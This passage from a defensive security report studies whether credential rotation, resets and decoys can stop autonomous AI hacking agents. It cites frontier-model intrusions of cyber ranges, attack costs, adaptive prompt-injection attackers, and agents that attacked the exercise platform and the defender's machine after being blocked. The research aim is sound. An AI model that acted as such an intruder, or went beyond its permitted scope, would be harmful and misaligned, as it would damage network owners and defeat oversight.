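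The sample left out accounts in which the researchers could not crack a suitable password, so 41% may be too high for the university as a whole. If the attack had failed on every omitted account, the rate would have been about 31%. But the program looked only for changes to individual characters and blocks of text, so it would have missed someone who moved from one child's name to the next. Zhang and colleagues thought such links might be much harder to exploit automatically, but an AI agent that has read the victim's email could now try to.

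The attack failed in 59% of the accounts tested, so expiry can shut out some thieves. Even when it does, a thief who steals a password at a random point in a three-month cycle has about six weeks, on average, to use it.

Chiasson and van Oorschot, in *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies* (2015), calculated that periodic password changes add little protection against an attacker who doesn't know the old password and has to guess from scratch. The arithmetic is the same as for any blind search. The table assumes that every possible password is equally likely and that each new one is unrelated to the last.

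| Share of possible passwords the attacker can try in a year | Chance of success with no changes | With a change every three months | With a change every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 68% | 63% |
| Half | 50% | 41% | 39% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.996% | 0.995% |

If the attacker can try only 1% of the possible passwords, changing the password daily makes almost no difference to the 1% chance of a correct guess. Adding one random letter would cut that chance to about 0.04%.

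Expiry may also lead people to pick easy passwords or reuse ones from other accounts, a concern cited in *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* by Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues.

Under NIST's current guidelines, services must not make users change passwords periodically, but must force a change if there is evidence that a password has been compromised. They must also require at least 15 characters for a password used without a second factor, reject passwords on a list of common ones, and limit failed attempts.

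The ban applies to passwords but not to machine keys. A randomly generated key gives no clue to the next one, and replacing it on a schedule disables forgotten copies in old files and backups. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, still recommends regular rotation of credentials for cloud accounts and automated software pipelines. Scheduled rotation, like a scheduled reset, works even when nobody has noticed a theft.

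### How soon someone uses an exposed key

To measure how quickly people find exposed keys, researchers publish a working key as a trap and record when someone uses it. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports the shortest time, within a minute, for a key to Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS). ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* describes a test by the company Cybenari in which the first use came after 127 seconds. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a larger test, in which the company put AWS keys in 75 private code repositories and then made the repositories public. They stayed undiscovered for about six minutes.

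These tests come from companies and measure the first use of a key, which isn't always an attack. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, also saw keys posted on GitHub tested within minutes, but almost all the attempts came from one company. Keys posted elsewhere went untested for days.

Academic evidence confirms that some people who find credentials try to break in, though it gives no comparable time. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) describes cloud storage folders that researchers set up as traps. In eight cases, attackers tried to get into a server by following login instructions they had found in the files. An AI agent could read and act on such instructions without waiting for a person.

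The next table compares several rotation periods with a time to first use of six minutes, assuming that the key leaks at a random point in its life and that its replacement doesn't leak.

| Key changes every | Chance that the key still works at first use | Average time left to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 99.995% | 45 days |
| Day | 99.6% | 12 hours |
| Hour | 90% | 24 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 60% | 3 minutes |
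| 5 minutes | 0% | None |

Replacing credentials every 90 days, which is common for cloud keys, almost never prevents the first use of a stolen credential. Replacing them hourly usually doesn't either, but it leaves the thief with 24 minutes of access instead of 45 days.

Many owners go more than 90 days without replacing an exposed key. Demir and colleagues searched the home pages of about ten million websites, as recorded in September 2025, and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. These had been public for 12 months on average, and some for five years. The average excludes keys that owners had already revoked, as they often had. Only 19% of the 1,515 apparent AWS credentials on these pages still worked.

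The researchers then emailed the owners, recommending that they remove the keys from their websites and revoke them. Within two weeks, the number of exposures fell by half, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%. After almost six months, 56% of the keys that the researchers could check at the start still worked. A key that is removed from a page but not revoked can still work for anyone who has already copied it.

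By then, the number of exposures had risen again, from 706 to 1,019. Demir and colleagues think owners had probably published keys again by accident. Most of the exposed keys in JavaScript files were in bundles, which build tools create by combining many pieces of code into one file. If the build tool still puts the key in the bundle, a developer who replaces the key will publish the new one with the next version of the site.

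### How attackers returned to Trivy

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many organizations run it automatically whenever they build software, so an attacker who controls Trivy can steal credentials from all of them.

According to StepSecurity (2026), an "autonomous bot" called hackerbot-claw stole an access token from the Trivy project on February 28, 2026, by exploiting a flaw in one of its automated workflows. The token belonged to a service account, and at least 33 workflows used it, according to Snyk, another security company. The attacker used the token to delete old releases and steal more credentials.

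Aqua Security disclosed this attack on March 1 and rotated its credentials. The company admits in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and left the attacker with working credentials. On March 19, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of a related tool's 77 version labels to malicious code. The maintainers discovered this about three hours later and removed the malicious files.

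Three days later, the attacker published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. Aqua Security concluded that the attacker had regained access after the first attempt at containment, but it doesn't say which credential or flaw allowed this.

OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), a public vulnerability record, gives a likely explanation for the March 19 attack. The maintainers didn't revoke all the credentials together, and the rotation took a few days. During that time, the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets.

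Suppose an attacker has stolen two of a project's credentials, A and B, each of which can read the project's stored secrets. On Monday the maintainers replace A, and the attacker uses B to read the new A. On Tuesday they replace B, and the attacker uses the new A to read the new B. The maintainers have now replaced both credentials, but the attacker still has working copies.

Routine rotation often includes a deliberate overlap, when the old key keeps working until every program has received the new one, so that nothing breaks. After a theft, the same overlap gives the thief time to collect the replacements, and an automated attacker that checks for new secrets every minute has 60 chances in an hour.

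To avoid this, the defender has to revoke every credential the attacker may hold before issuing new ones, and create the new ones on a system the attacker can't read. Programs that depend on the old credentials stop working in the meantime. At Trivy, revoking the stolen service account token would have affected at least 33 workflows, which may help explain why maintainers prefer to rotate gradually.

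*Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* (itaysk, 2026), the maintainers' closing statement, reports a full reset that invalidated every earlier credential. The maintainers also tightened access and changed how they release software. The original theft had exploited a workflow, so new credentials alone would have left the project open to another theft of the same kind.

It is not entirely clear who carried out each stage. The malware from March 19 contains the name of TeamPCP, a group known for attacks on cloud systems, and Aqua considers the group's involvement plausible but not certain. The case is therefore good evidence that incomplete rotation fails, but weaker evidence about AI agents.

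### Keys that the thief creates

The malicious version of Trivy searched the computers it ran on for passwords, keys and tokens. One of its victims was the European Commission, which received it through normal software updates. CERT-EU found that the attacker obtained one of the Commission's AWS keys on March 19 and began looking for more secrets the same day. The attacker also used the stolen key to create a new access key for an existing user.

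The Commission's security team received its first alerts on March 24 and disabled both the stolen key and the new one the next day. By then, the attacker had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, which another group published on March 28.

If the Commission had been replacing this key every 90 days, a routine replacement would have had only about a 7% chance of falling within those six days. Even if it had, the key the attacker created would have kept working. A defender therefore has to look for credentials created since the theft, as well as those known to be stolen.

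A short-lived token has the same problem if its holder can use it to create lasting credentials. For example, a thief who uses a one-hour token to create a permanent key may gain permanent access. The defender can prevent this by limiting the token's permissions.

Limiting what a credential can access restricts what a thief can do with it, whereas rotation only limits how long a stolen credential works. Demir and colleagues found 119 working GitHub tokens that together gave access to 9,720 code repositories. One token gave access to 3,496, and 20 of the tokens allowed changes to automated workflows, which an attacker could use to steal further secrets. A stolen token that can only read one repository exposes only that repository, however long the token works. Some operators of AI agents also keep credentials out of the agent's environment and have a separate program make approved requests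 for the agent.

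## What it costs an AI agent to attack again from scratch

An AI agent with no notes or exploits from earlier attacks can now break into a hardened test network for about $168 in model fees, but it typically needs more than 15 hours. Daily resets would do little to hinder such an agent. Hourly resets would probably keep it out for now, provided they erased all its progress. An agent that has kept notes or a working exploit can probably get back in much faster, but researchers have rarely measured this.

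### A hardened company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking ability of AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models solved the hardest one, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

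Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its three separate groups of Windows systems, which are for the corporate network, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on individual machines. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for models to find.

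The agent started on a Linux machine connected to the network, with no account on the company's Windows systems. Its only instruction was to recover the hash (the scrambled form) of the research group's main administrator password. To attack the protected services, it formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired its own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost | Cost per hour |
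|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | About $11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 | About $10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | | |

The last column divides the median cost by the median time. The newer model is cheaper because it finishes sooner, not because its hourly cost is lower. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Because there were only 12 runs, the model's true success rate could still be as low as about three in four.

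Several test conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI responded to alerts. One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the systems lacked the latest patches. A setup error in a router also let the agent fake connections from inside the network, so it could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Without that error, the attack might have taken longer and cost more. But AISI notes that a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results.

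The $168 covers only using the model. A real attacker would also need a way to reach the network and a model that would carry out the attack, which the safeguards on the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra may prevent. Some attackers may turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that these trail closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But they are much cheaper to run, and their safeguards are easy to bypass.

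If the same lag applied to Zero Energy, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's November result between about March and June 2027. But AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

### A similar test in 2025

Zero Energy uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's users and computers. More than 90% of the world's thousand largest companies rely on it, according to industry studies cited in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025). An attack method that works on one such network is therefore often useful on others.

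In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) tested an agent on a deliberately vulnerable Active Directory network that human testers use for practice. The agent started inside the network, as if an earlier break-in had succeeded. One part of the agent kept the overall plan as a tree of tasks, while another ran the commands for each task and reported back.

In one run, the agent obtained data encrypted with a key made from a user's password. It then tried passwords until one decrypted the data, and took over the account without human help. An attacker can do this guessing on their own computer, so changing the user's password would hinder the attack more than resetting the environment would.

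Happe concludes that the models had enough hacking knowledge but gave inconsistent results from run to run, and that their cost compared well with that of human testers. Less than two years later, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research systems of a hardened network in all 12 runs. The two tests had different networks and goals, so comparing their costs wouldn't show how fast attacks are getting cheaper.

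### Four hundred attacks on one target

A dozen runs are too few to show how much an agent's results vary. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, gave four models the same instructions and ran each one 100 times against the same server. The server had three easy ways in: a web shop with an SQL injection flaw, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone read a list of credentials. The agent had up to 25 steps per run, and a run counted as a full success if the agent exploited all three.

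| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Different attack sequences | Copies needed for a 95% chance of at least one full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 4 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 69 | 11 |

The last column is calculated from the success rates, assuming that copies succeed or fail independently. Claude ran with a higher randomness setting than the others, so its number of attack sequences isn't comparable with theirs.

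The study tested small or older models against an easy target, so it is better evidence of how runs differ than of what current agents can do. GPT-4o-mini almost never took the same route twice, so a monitor that looks for one known sequence of actions would miss most of its attacks. But all four models usually began with a network scan, and those that got in typically did so within 15 to 30 seconds.

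The models also failed in different ways. The qwen model reported the job finished before it was in 52 runs, and GPT-4o-mini ran out of steps in 23. Gemini stopped early in eight runs because the server didn't answer a routine test message and appeared to be offline. An operator could fix many of these failures by restarting a copy that stops too soon or allowing more steps, so the rates depend partly on the software around the model.

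### Whether copies fail independently

The earlier three-stage example assumed that a hundred copies of an agent succeed or fail independently. Results for three of the models in Erdem's study are consistent with this, since their success rates showed no significant trend over the 100 runs. But the runs took place one after another, so the study doesn't show whether copies attacking at the same time would interfere with each other, for example by locking an account or overloading the server.

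Claude's runs were clearly not independent. Anthropic's service ran short of capacity that night and rejected 91 of 1,135 requests. Erdem's program didn't retry them, which cut 39 runs short. The other 61 runs all succeeded. The rejections came in clusters. Only 8% of all requests failed, but after one rejection, the next step in the same run failed 88% of the time. The web attack worked 84% of the time in the first 50 runs and 54% in the last 50.

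If an outage stops either every copy or none, a hundred copies launched together have the same 61% chance of success as one. A provider can deliberately cause the same kind of shared failure by canceling the attacker's account. Copies spread over several providers and accounts would be harder to stop this way.

Copies of one model also share its limits. A model with an average success rate of 50% over many networks might succeed half the time on each one, and ten copies would then almost always get into any given network. But it might instead always succeed on half of the networks and never on the rest, so ten copies would do no better than one. The results on Zero Energy look more like the second case, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successors succeeded every time. A defender therefore can't tell from an average success rate how much extra copies would help an attacker.

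Copies can also help each other if they have somewhere to leave messages. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) describes how 1,196 agents in the 2026 OpenAI incident began independently and then found a shared message board.

### A budget for forced restarts

If every reset forced an agent to spend another $168, hourly resets would cost its operator about $4,000 a day. A criminal group might pay that for a valuable target. But a median run also takes 15.4 hours, so an agent that lost all its progress every hour would never get in.

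The next table is based on three assumptions: every attack takes the median time, a reset erases all progress, and the agent starts again immediately. It excludes anything the agent spends after getting in.

| Resets | GPT-6.2 Astra: share of time in control | Cost per day | GPT-6 Astra: share of time in control | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 91% | $24 | 75% | $61 |
| Daily | 36% | $168 | 0% | $242 |
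| Hourly | 0% | $262 | 0% | $242 |

Under daily resets, GPT-6.2 Astra's operator pays $168 for about 8.6 hours of control, or just under $20 an hour. An ordinary rented server costs far less, so an attacker who only wants computing power would lose money. But an attacker who wants to copy the company's research once would pay only the first $168.

Real run times vary, which helps an attacker who can afford to run several copies at once. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5.3 hours. If an operator started 12 copies together and the first got in after 5.3 hours, the attempt would cost roughly $600 to $700. Resets every six hours might therefore stop most single copies but not a group of 12. Hourly resets would have stopped every run that AISI recorded.

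In practice, a reset is unlikely to erase all of the agent's progress. The agent in AISI's test worked from its own Linux machine, where it could keep its notes and tools. If enough of its work survives the resets, the operator could run about 15 copies at different stages, so that one finishes every hour, and reach even the 24 successes a day that the $4,000 pays for.

### First discovery and repetition

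AISI's figures are for a first attack, in which the agent has to find out how to get in. Suppose an agent with saved notes can repeat the attack in ten minutes. At that hypothetical speed and $11 an hour, each return would cost about $1.80. Under daily resets, a month of access would cost about $220, including the first attack, compared with about $5,000 if the agent started from scratch every day. Under hourly resets, the agent with notes would control the network 83% of the time for about $44 a day.

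Evidence from known flaws suggests that finding a flaw is the harder part of an attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine described earlier. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have seen the older flaws, or similar ones, in its training data, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

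CTFusion, a benchmark that uses hacking puzzles, gives more direct evidence of memorization. It is listed in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 81 papers. CTFusion's developers found 71 cases in which a model had apparently memorized a solution, and success fell by 29% when they removed these cases. A model's weights can thus store well-known attacks, which resetting the environment can't erase.

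Agents do find new flaws, but less reliably. Happe describes how the security researcher Sean Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on part of the Linux kernel's code, with the same instructions each time. It found a previously unknown flaw in eight runs. At that rate, an attacker would need 36 independent runs for a 95% chance of finding the flaw. A copy of the agent that finds it can then pass the finding to all the others.

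The security company Irregular tests models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not closely match what is hard for a model. Neither model has yet been shown to solve an elite challenge with any number of copies.

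There is little data on how much time notes save. The closest measurement comes from an oversight in Erdem's study. A tool for attacking databases stored its findings on the attacker's machine, and Erdem didn't clear them between runs. The tool could reuse them in 398 of the 400 runs, which saved an estimated 5 to 30 seconds on one step. That is a large saving for an attack that first succeeds within 15 to 30 seconds, but it made little difference to the whole run.

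The agents spent most of the time in those runs waiting for tools to finish. In a typical run, the model's own computing took 4.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the model. Notes can save an agent from working something out again, but they can't speed up a slow download. They would probably save much more time on a network like Zero Energy, where the agent has to do original research before it can get in.

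If the defender finds and closes the route the agent used, the notes lose much of their value and the agent has to discover another route. The $168 is then a better guide to the cost of returning, as long as one exists.

### How fast the cost may fall

If the cost of attacking Zero Energy fell 13-fold a year, a run would cost about $13 after one year and $1 after two. The daily budget for hourly restarts would fall from $4,000 to about $310 and then $24.

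The price of one attack task has fallen faster than that. *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, a company that sells a tool for finding flaws, reports a test of whether generally available models could find a critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine that was not in their training data. An early attempt took 25 hours and $350 and did not find it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September another model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. The company chose this single flaw, and finding a flaw costs less than turning it into a working attack.

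Other factors could slow the fall in cost. Defenders of a real network can use the same cheaper models to find and fix its flaws, whereas a test network can stay the same from year to year. Some of an attack's costs also don't depend on the price of the model, such as renting machines or replacing accounts that providers have cancelled.

Lower prices can also raise the success rate, because the same money buys a longer attempt. Providers charge by the token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. In its spring tests, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to that limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens.

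Cheaper models don't necessarily finish sooner, however, and speed determines whether an attack fits between two resets. The median time fell by a factor of 2.8 between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Another improvement of that size would cut it to about five and a half hours, and getting it below one hour would take three such improvements.

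## Tests of AI attackers against defenses that change or deceive

There is almost no direct evidence on how AI agents cope with moving target defenses. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv, limited to papers from 2025 on, found no experiment in which a defender changed addresses or reset machines on a schedule while a language-model agent was attacking. The searches did not cover news or company websites, so such a test may exist elsewhere. In one of the two closest experiments, an agent had little trouble with a simulated network whose addresses were new to it. In the other, a defender changed passwords during an attack, which roughly tripled the time the agent needed but didn't stop it.

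In much of the recent work that combines AI with moving target defenses, the defender uses the AI. Farhad and colleagues describe studies in which defenders use reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, to decide when and how to change the network.

### New addresses before the attack

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attacking programs still work after a network's addresses change. The simulated company network had 11 machines and a firewall between the employees' computers and the servers. The attacker started on an employee's computer and had 100 actions to find the server with the valuable data, break in and send the data out. The researchers made six versions of the network that differed only in their addresses. They trained most of the learning programs on five versions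 and tested all the attackers on the sixth.

| Attacker | Success on the new addresses |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning that reads the raw addresses | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on general features of each machine | 2% to 3% |
| Reinforcement learning with practice on the new network first | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning that identifies machines by their role | 66% |
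| Language-model agent (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) | 95% |

The program that read raw addresses had won every time on the networks it trained on. The language-model agent won 250 of 263 times, though it had no training on any version and kept no memory between attacks. It chose each action from the list of machines it had discovered so far, so their addresses didn't matter.

This is good evidence that new addresses alone don't protect a network from an agent that arrives without old notes. It is weaker evidence about changes during an attack. The agent could adapt, but the network didn't change during the attack, so the agent never held an outdated address, and no defender responded. A successful attack took 28 actions on average. If a change halfway through sent the agent back to the start, the attack would take about 42 actions, still well under the limit of 100. But 12 of the agent's 13 failures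 came from repeated invalid actions, and outdated addresses might cause more of these.

### New passwords during the attack

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing credential rotation. It used a professional training network of about 20 machines, modeled on a technology company. The attacker and the main defender were each a team of agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords, while the attacker had to find its own way in.

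The defender changed every password in the company's Windows domain and twice replaced the key that protects its login tickets. It also added firewall rules and blocked the attacker's address.

| Defender | Length of session | Machines fully compromised, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| None, first session | 5 hours 4 minutes | 6 |
| None, second session | 4 hours 11 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, which changed the passwords | 12 hours 9 minutes | 6 |
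| alias2-mini, a smaller model that did not | 4 hours 45 minutes | 11 |

The attacker still took over the domain, because the defender had left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker used them to log in, searched the logs and found the commands the defender had used to change passwords, which included a new administrator password. As at Trivy, the attacker could read the replacement credentials.

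Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the delay mainly to the password changes, but the firewall rules and the blocked address may also have contributed. The researchers tested each defender only once. The apparent drop from 11 compromised machines to six could be chance, since one of the undefended sessions also ended with six, after some workstations crashed. The delay is less likely to be chance, because the other three sessions all lasted about five hours or less. All the researchers work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, which are both cybersecurity companies.

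In a second exercise, with two linked organizations, the Opus defender lost no machines. It detected the attack after 32 minutes and blocked the attacker 16 minutes later. The attacker then spent six hours disguising its address and trying to tunnel through another machine, without success.

The exercise ended after less than seven hours, which may have been too short to show containment. Without a defender, the same attacker had needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take over this network, and it took only three machines in the first four hours. The smaller model also lost no machines, even though it put firewall rules in the wrong place. The network's existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts may have been enough to protect it in such a short test.

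The researchers also noticed that blocked attackers sometimes attacked the platform running the exercise and the defender's machine, so they had to add explicit limits to the agents' instructions. A containment test therefore has to monitor the systems around the target as well as the target.

### Defenders that respond to each step

The test in *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) most clearly shows the difference between a fixed script and an attacker that can change its plan. The attacker starts with access to a Windows server and tries to steal credentials, reach another machine or copy data out. After each round, an AI defender looks for signs of the attack in the system's logs, and an AI judge scores the defender's evidence from 0 to 100. If the score is 75 or more, the attacker loses the results of that round and may not reuse the detected actions.

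Zheng and Zhu compared four attackers, all running Claude Opus 4.7, against a defender with three levels of strength. The weakest defender reads logs full of ordinary activity, the middle one has clean logs and detection rules, and the strongest also has a description of the attacker's usual methods. They ran each attacker 100 times at each level.

| Attacker | Can it change its plan? | Weak defender | Medium | Strong |
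|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT | Yes, using the judge's explanation | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | Yes, but learns only whether a round succeeded | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| PentestGPT, with a person entering its commands | To some extent | 70% | 41% | 12% |
| Aurora, which writes its whole script in advance | No | 84% | 20% | 0% |

In Zheng and Zhu's tests, the strong defender stopped all of Aurora's attacks but only about half of ZERO-APT's. Testing Aurora alone would have made the defender appear to stop every attack.

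In one of the five scenarios, the most obvious route was blocked from the start, which is the closest this test came to a change in the environment. Against the weak defender, Aurora won all 80 of its runs in the other scenarios but only 4 of 20 in this one, while ZERO-APT won 18 of 20 and Claude Code won 16 of 20. A defense that removes an expected route can therefore look very effective when tested against a script but do little against an agent.

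No addresses or credentials changed in these tests, so they measure the effect of detection. They may overstate ZERO-APT's performance, because the judge told it which evidence had exposed it, which a real intruder would seldom learn. On the other hand, an attack had to finish within 8 to 12 rounds, but a real agent could continue for much longer.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) is a more favorable test for the defender. In it, AI agents investigated suspicious traffic and could request that the network block a particular address. Ordinary software checked the form of each request before carrying it out. In 13 of 18 trials, the block contained an attack modeled on the DarkSide ransomware. In four trials, the software rejected the agent's report because it had the wrong format, and in one the agent decided not to act.

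The emulated attack always used the same control server, so one correct block ended it. An AI attacker could try another server, just as the blocked agents in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' exercise tried other addresses. The 13 successes show that the defending agents could identify a fixed server and have it blocked, but they are poor evidence that the same defense would contain an attacker that adapts.

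### Decoys beside the path and on it

Defenders can also plant decoys, such as a fake server (a honeypot) or a fake key that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Researchers have tested decoys against language-model agents more often than they have tested moving target defenses.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the effect of a decoy from the effect of fixing the underlying flaw. The target was a small web service that stored records and had a debugging page that leaked a working key. The attacker was a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Its instructions included the debugging page's location and the steps for exporting the records.

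With the leak in place, the agent exported the records in all 20 runs. The agent never exported them when Ghifiardi removed the page or when the page returned a decoy key instead. With the decoy, the system also detected the agent and cut it off in 19 of 20 runs. The decoy added detection, but all the measured prevention came from removing the real key. With only 20 runs per condition, the agent's true success rate against either defense could be as high as 16%.

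The position of a decoy also matters. In earlier single runs, Ghifiardi left the leak in place and put decoys elsewhere on the service. A somewhat larger model found the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy.

A related test suggests that an alarm can revoke access faster than an agent can react. After the attacker logged in to a decoy server, the service refused the attacker's otherwise valid key within 303 milliseconds, while a legitimate user completed all 100 requests. But the system blocked only the client that had accessed the decoy. In a test with several attacking agents, three used the decoy key and lost access, while the others kept theirs. In another test, a legitimate AI agent ignored the valid key it had been given, tried the decoy and was cut off.

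*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a larger effect from a test of a defense called Agent-Trap, in which decoys placed beside a real flaw reduced the attackers' success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%. But if two copies of an attacker succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 95.7%, so a second copy would cancel almost the entire benefit.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* proposes a stricter design in which the system, once it has identified an attacker, sends all that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the service. As long as the isolation holds, even a working exploit would reach only the copy. The design doesn't help against an attacker the system has not recognized.

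*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, which Ayzenshteyn and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, exploits language models' biases, their limited memory and the way they split text into tokens. It hides real assets, plants false ones and traps agents in loops. According to *Rouxii* (2026), which describes AI attackers built to expect deception, the defense protected 11 machines from hacking competitions with a reported success rate of 100%. Most of the techniques worked without prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the agent will read).

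As He and colleagues point out, an agent chooses its actions based on the documents and tool outputs it reads, so a defender can redirect it without any access to the model. The agent therefore can't avoid this kind of attack just by ignoring instructions from strangers.

### Wasting an agent's effort

Changing a target's address wastes an agent's effort only until the agent notices the failed connection and scans again. A convincing decoy keeps responding, so an agent may keep spending time and money on it until its budget runs out.

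Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, describe the attacker's decision with a simple formula:

expected gain = p × q × V − C

Here V is the target's value to the attacker, and C is the cost of the attack. p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of reaching the target, and q rates, from 0 to 1, how genuine and useful the attacker expects the result to be. Changing addresses mainly increases C. Decoys can also lower p and q, because the attacker may doubt that a server or a stolen file is real.

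Suppose a database is worth $10,000 to an attacker, p is 50% and q is 0.9. The attack is then worth up to $4,500. If it costs $168, as on AISI's hardened network, the defender would have to make it about 27 times as expensive to remove the profit. If the cost stayed the same, q would have to fall below about 0.03, so the attacker would have to believe that almost everything on the network was fake. Both are hard to achieve, but an attacker after something worth only $400 would be much easier to deter.

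Cantelli-Forti and colleagues measured what deception costs the defender, but not how much an attacker wastes. Each session with their decoy cost about 63% less than with one in which a language model writes every response.

In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) measured how much money an attacker based on OpenAI's o3-mini wasted on honeypots when it faced eight of them and 12 vulnerable machines. Without a rule for giving up, the attacker spent about 50 cents on each honeypot it entered. The researchers then gave it a tool that checked whether commands had believable effects and whether the machine could connect to an outside server, which cut the waste to about four cents.

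The check was perfect in this test partly because the researchers had blocked outbound connections from the honeypots but not from the real machines. A defender can remove this clue by blocking outbound connections from real servers that don't need them, which would also limit what an intruder can do on those servers.

Resets can make decoys less convincing. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues point out that a returning attacker may notice that uploaded tools have vanished or that a server's identifying key has changed. They propose giving each recognized attacker a separate decoy that keeps its state between visits. Resets are less likely to give a decoy away if the real machines also reset, because vanished files would then be normal, or if the agent has kept no notes to compare the decoy with.

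### Results on older models

Many of these tests used models that were small or old by late 2026. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,400 attacking agents, all running a modified version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. A large number of runs measures that model's behavior precisely, but does not show how a newer model would behave.

Weak attackers, such as scripted ones, can make a defense look better than it is. In one of Ghifiardi's tests with several agents, no records got out, but all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist, so the agents would have failed without any defense.

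Results that depend on a model's weaknesses are the most likely to go out of date. A trap that fills an agent's memory may stop working on a model with more memory or on an agent that stores its notes in files. Better reasoning could also help an agent recognize a decoy. However, a more capable agent may explore more of a network and touch more decoys, so newer models won't necessarily be harder to detect.

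Removing a leaked key should work just as well against a newer model, because the agent can't use a key that isn't there. But a newer model may find another way in, so a defense that stopped Opus 4.6 or 4.7 needs testing again against current models.

*Rouxii* cites an experiment in which professional human attackers made less progress after just hearing that there might be decoys. *Stinging the Swarm* could test whether agents react similarly, because one group of 600 gets a warning about honeypots.

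### A defender that forgets

Resets can also erase what a defender has learned. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested attacks on AI agents that process outside content, such as messages containing hidden instructions. The attacker, another language model, saw the defender's earlier responses and could change its approach over 15 rounds. The defender treated every message as the start of a new conversation.

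In the first round, 0% to 1% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds. The attacker could use each refusal to improve the next message, but the defender couldn't tell that someone had already tried several times.

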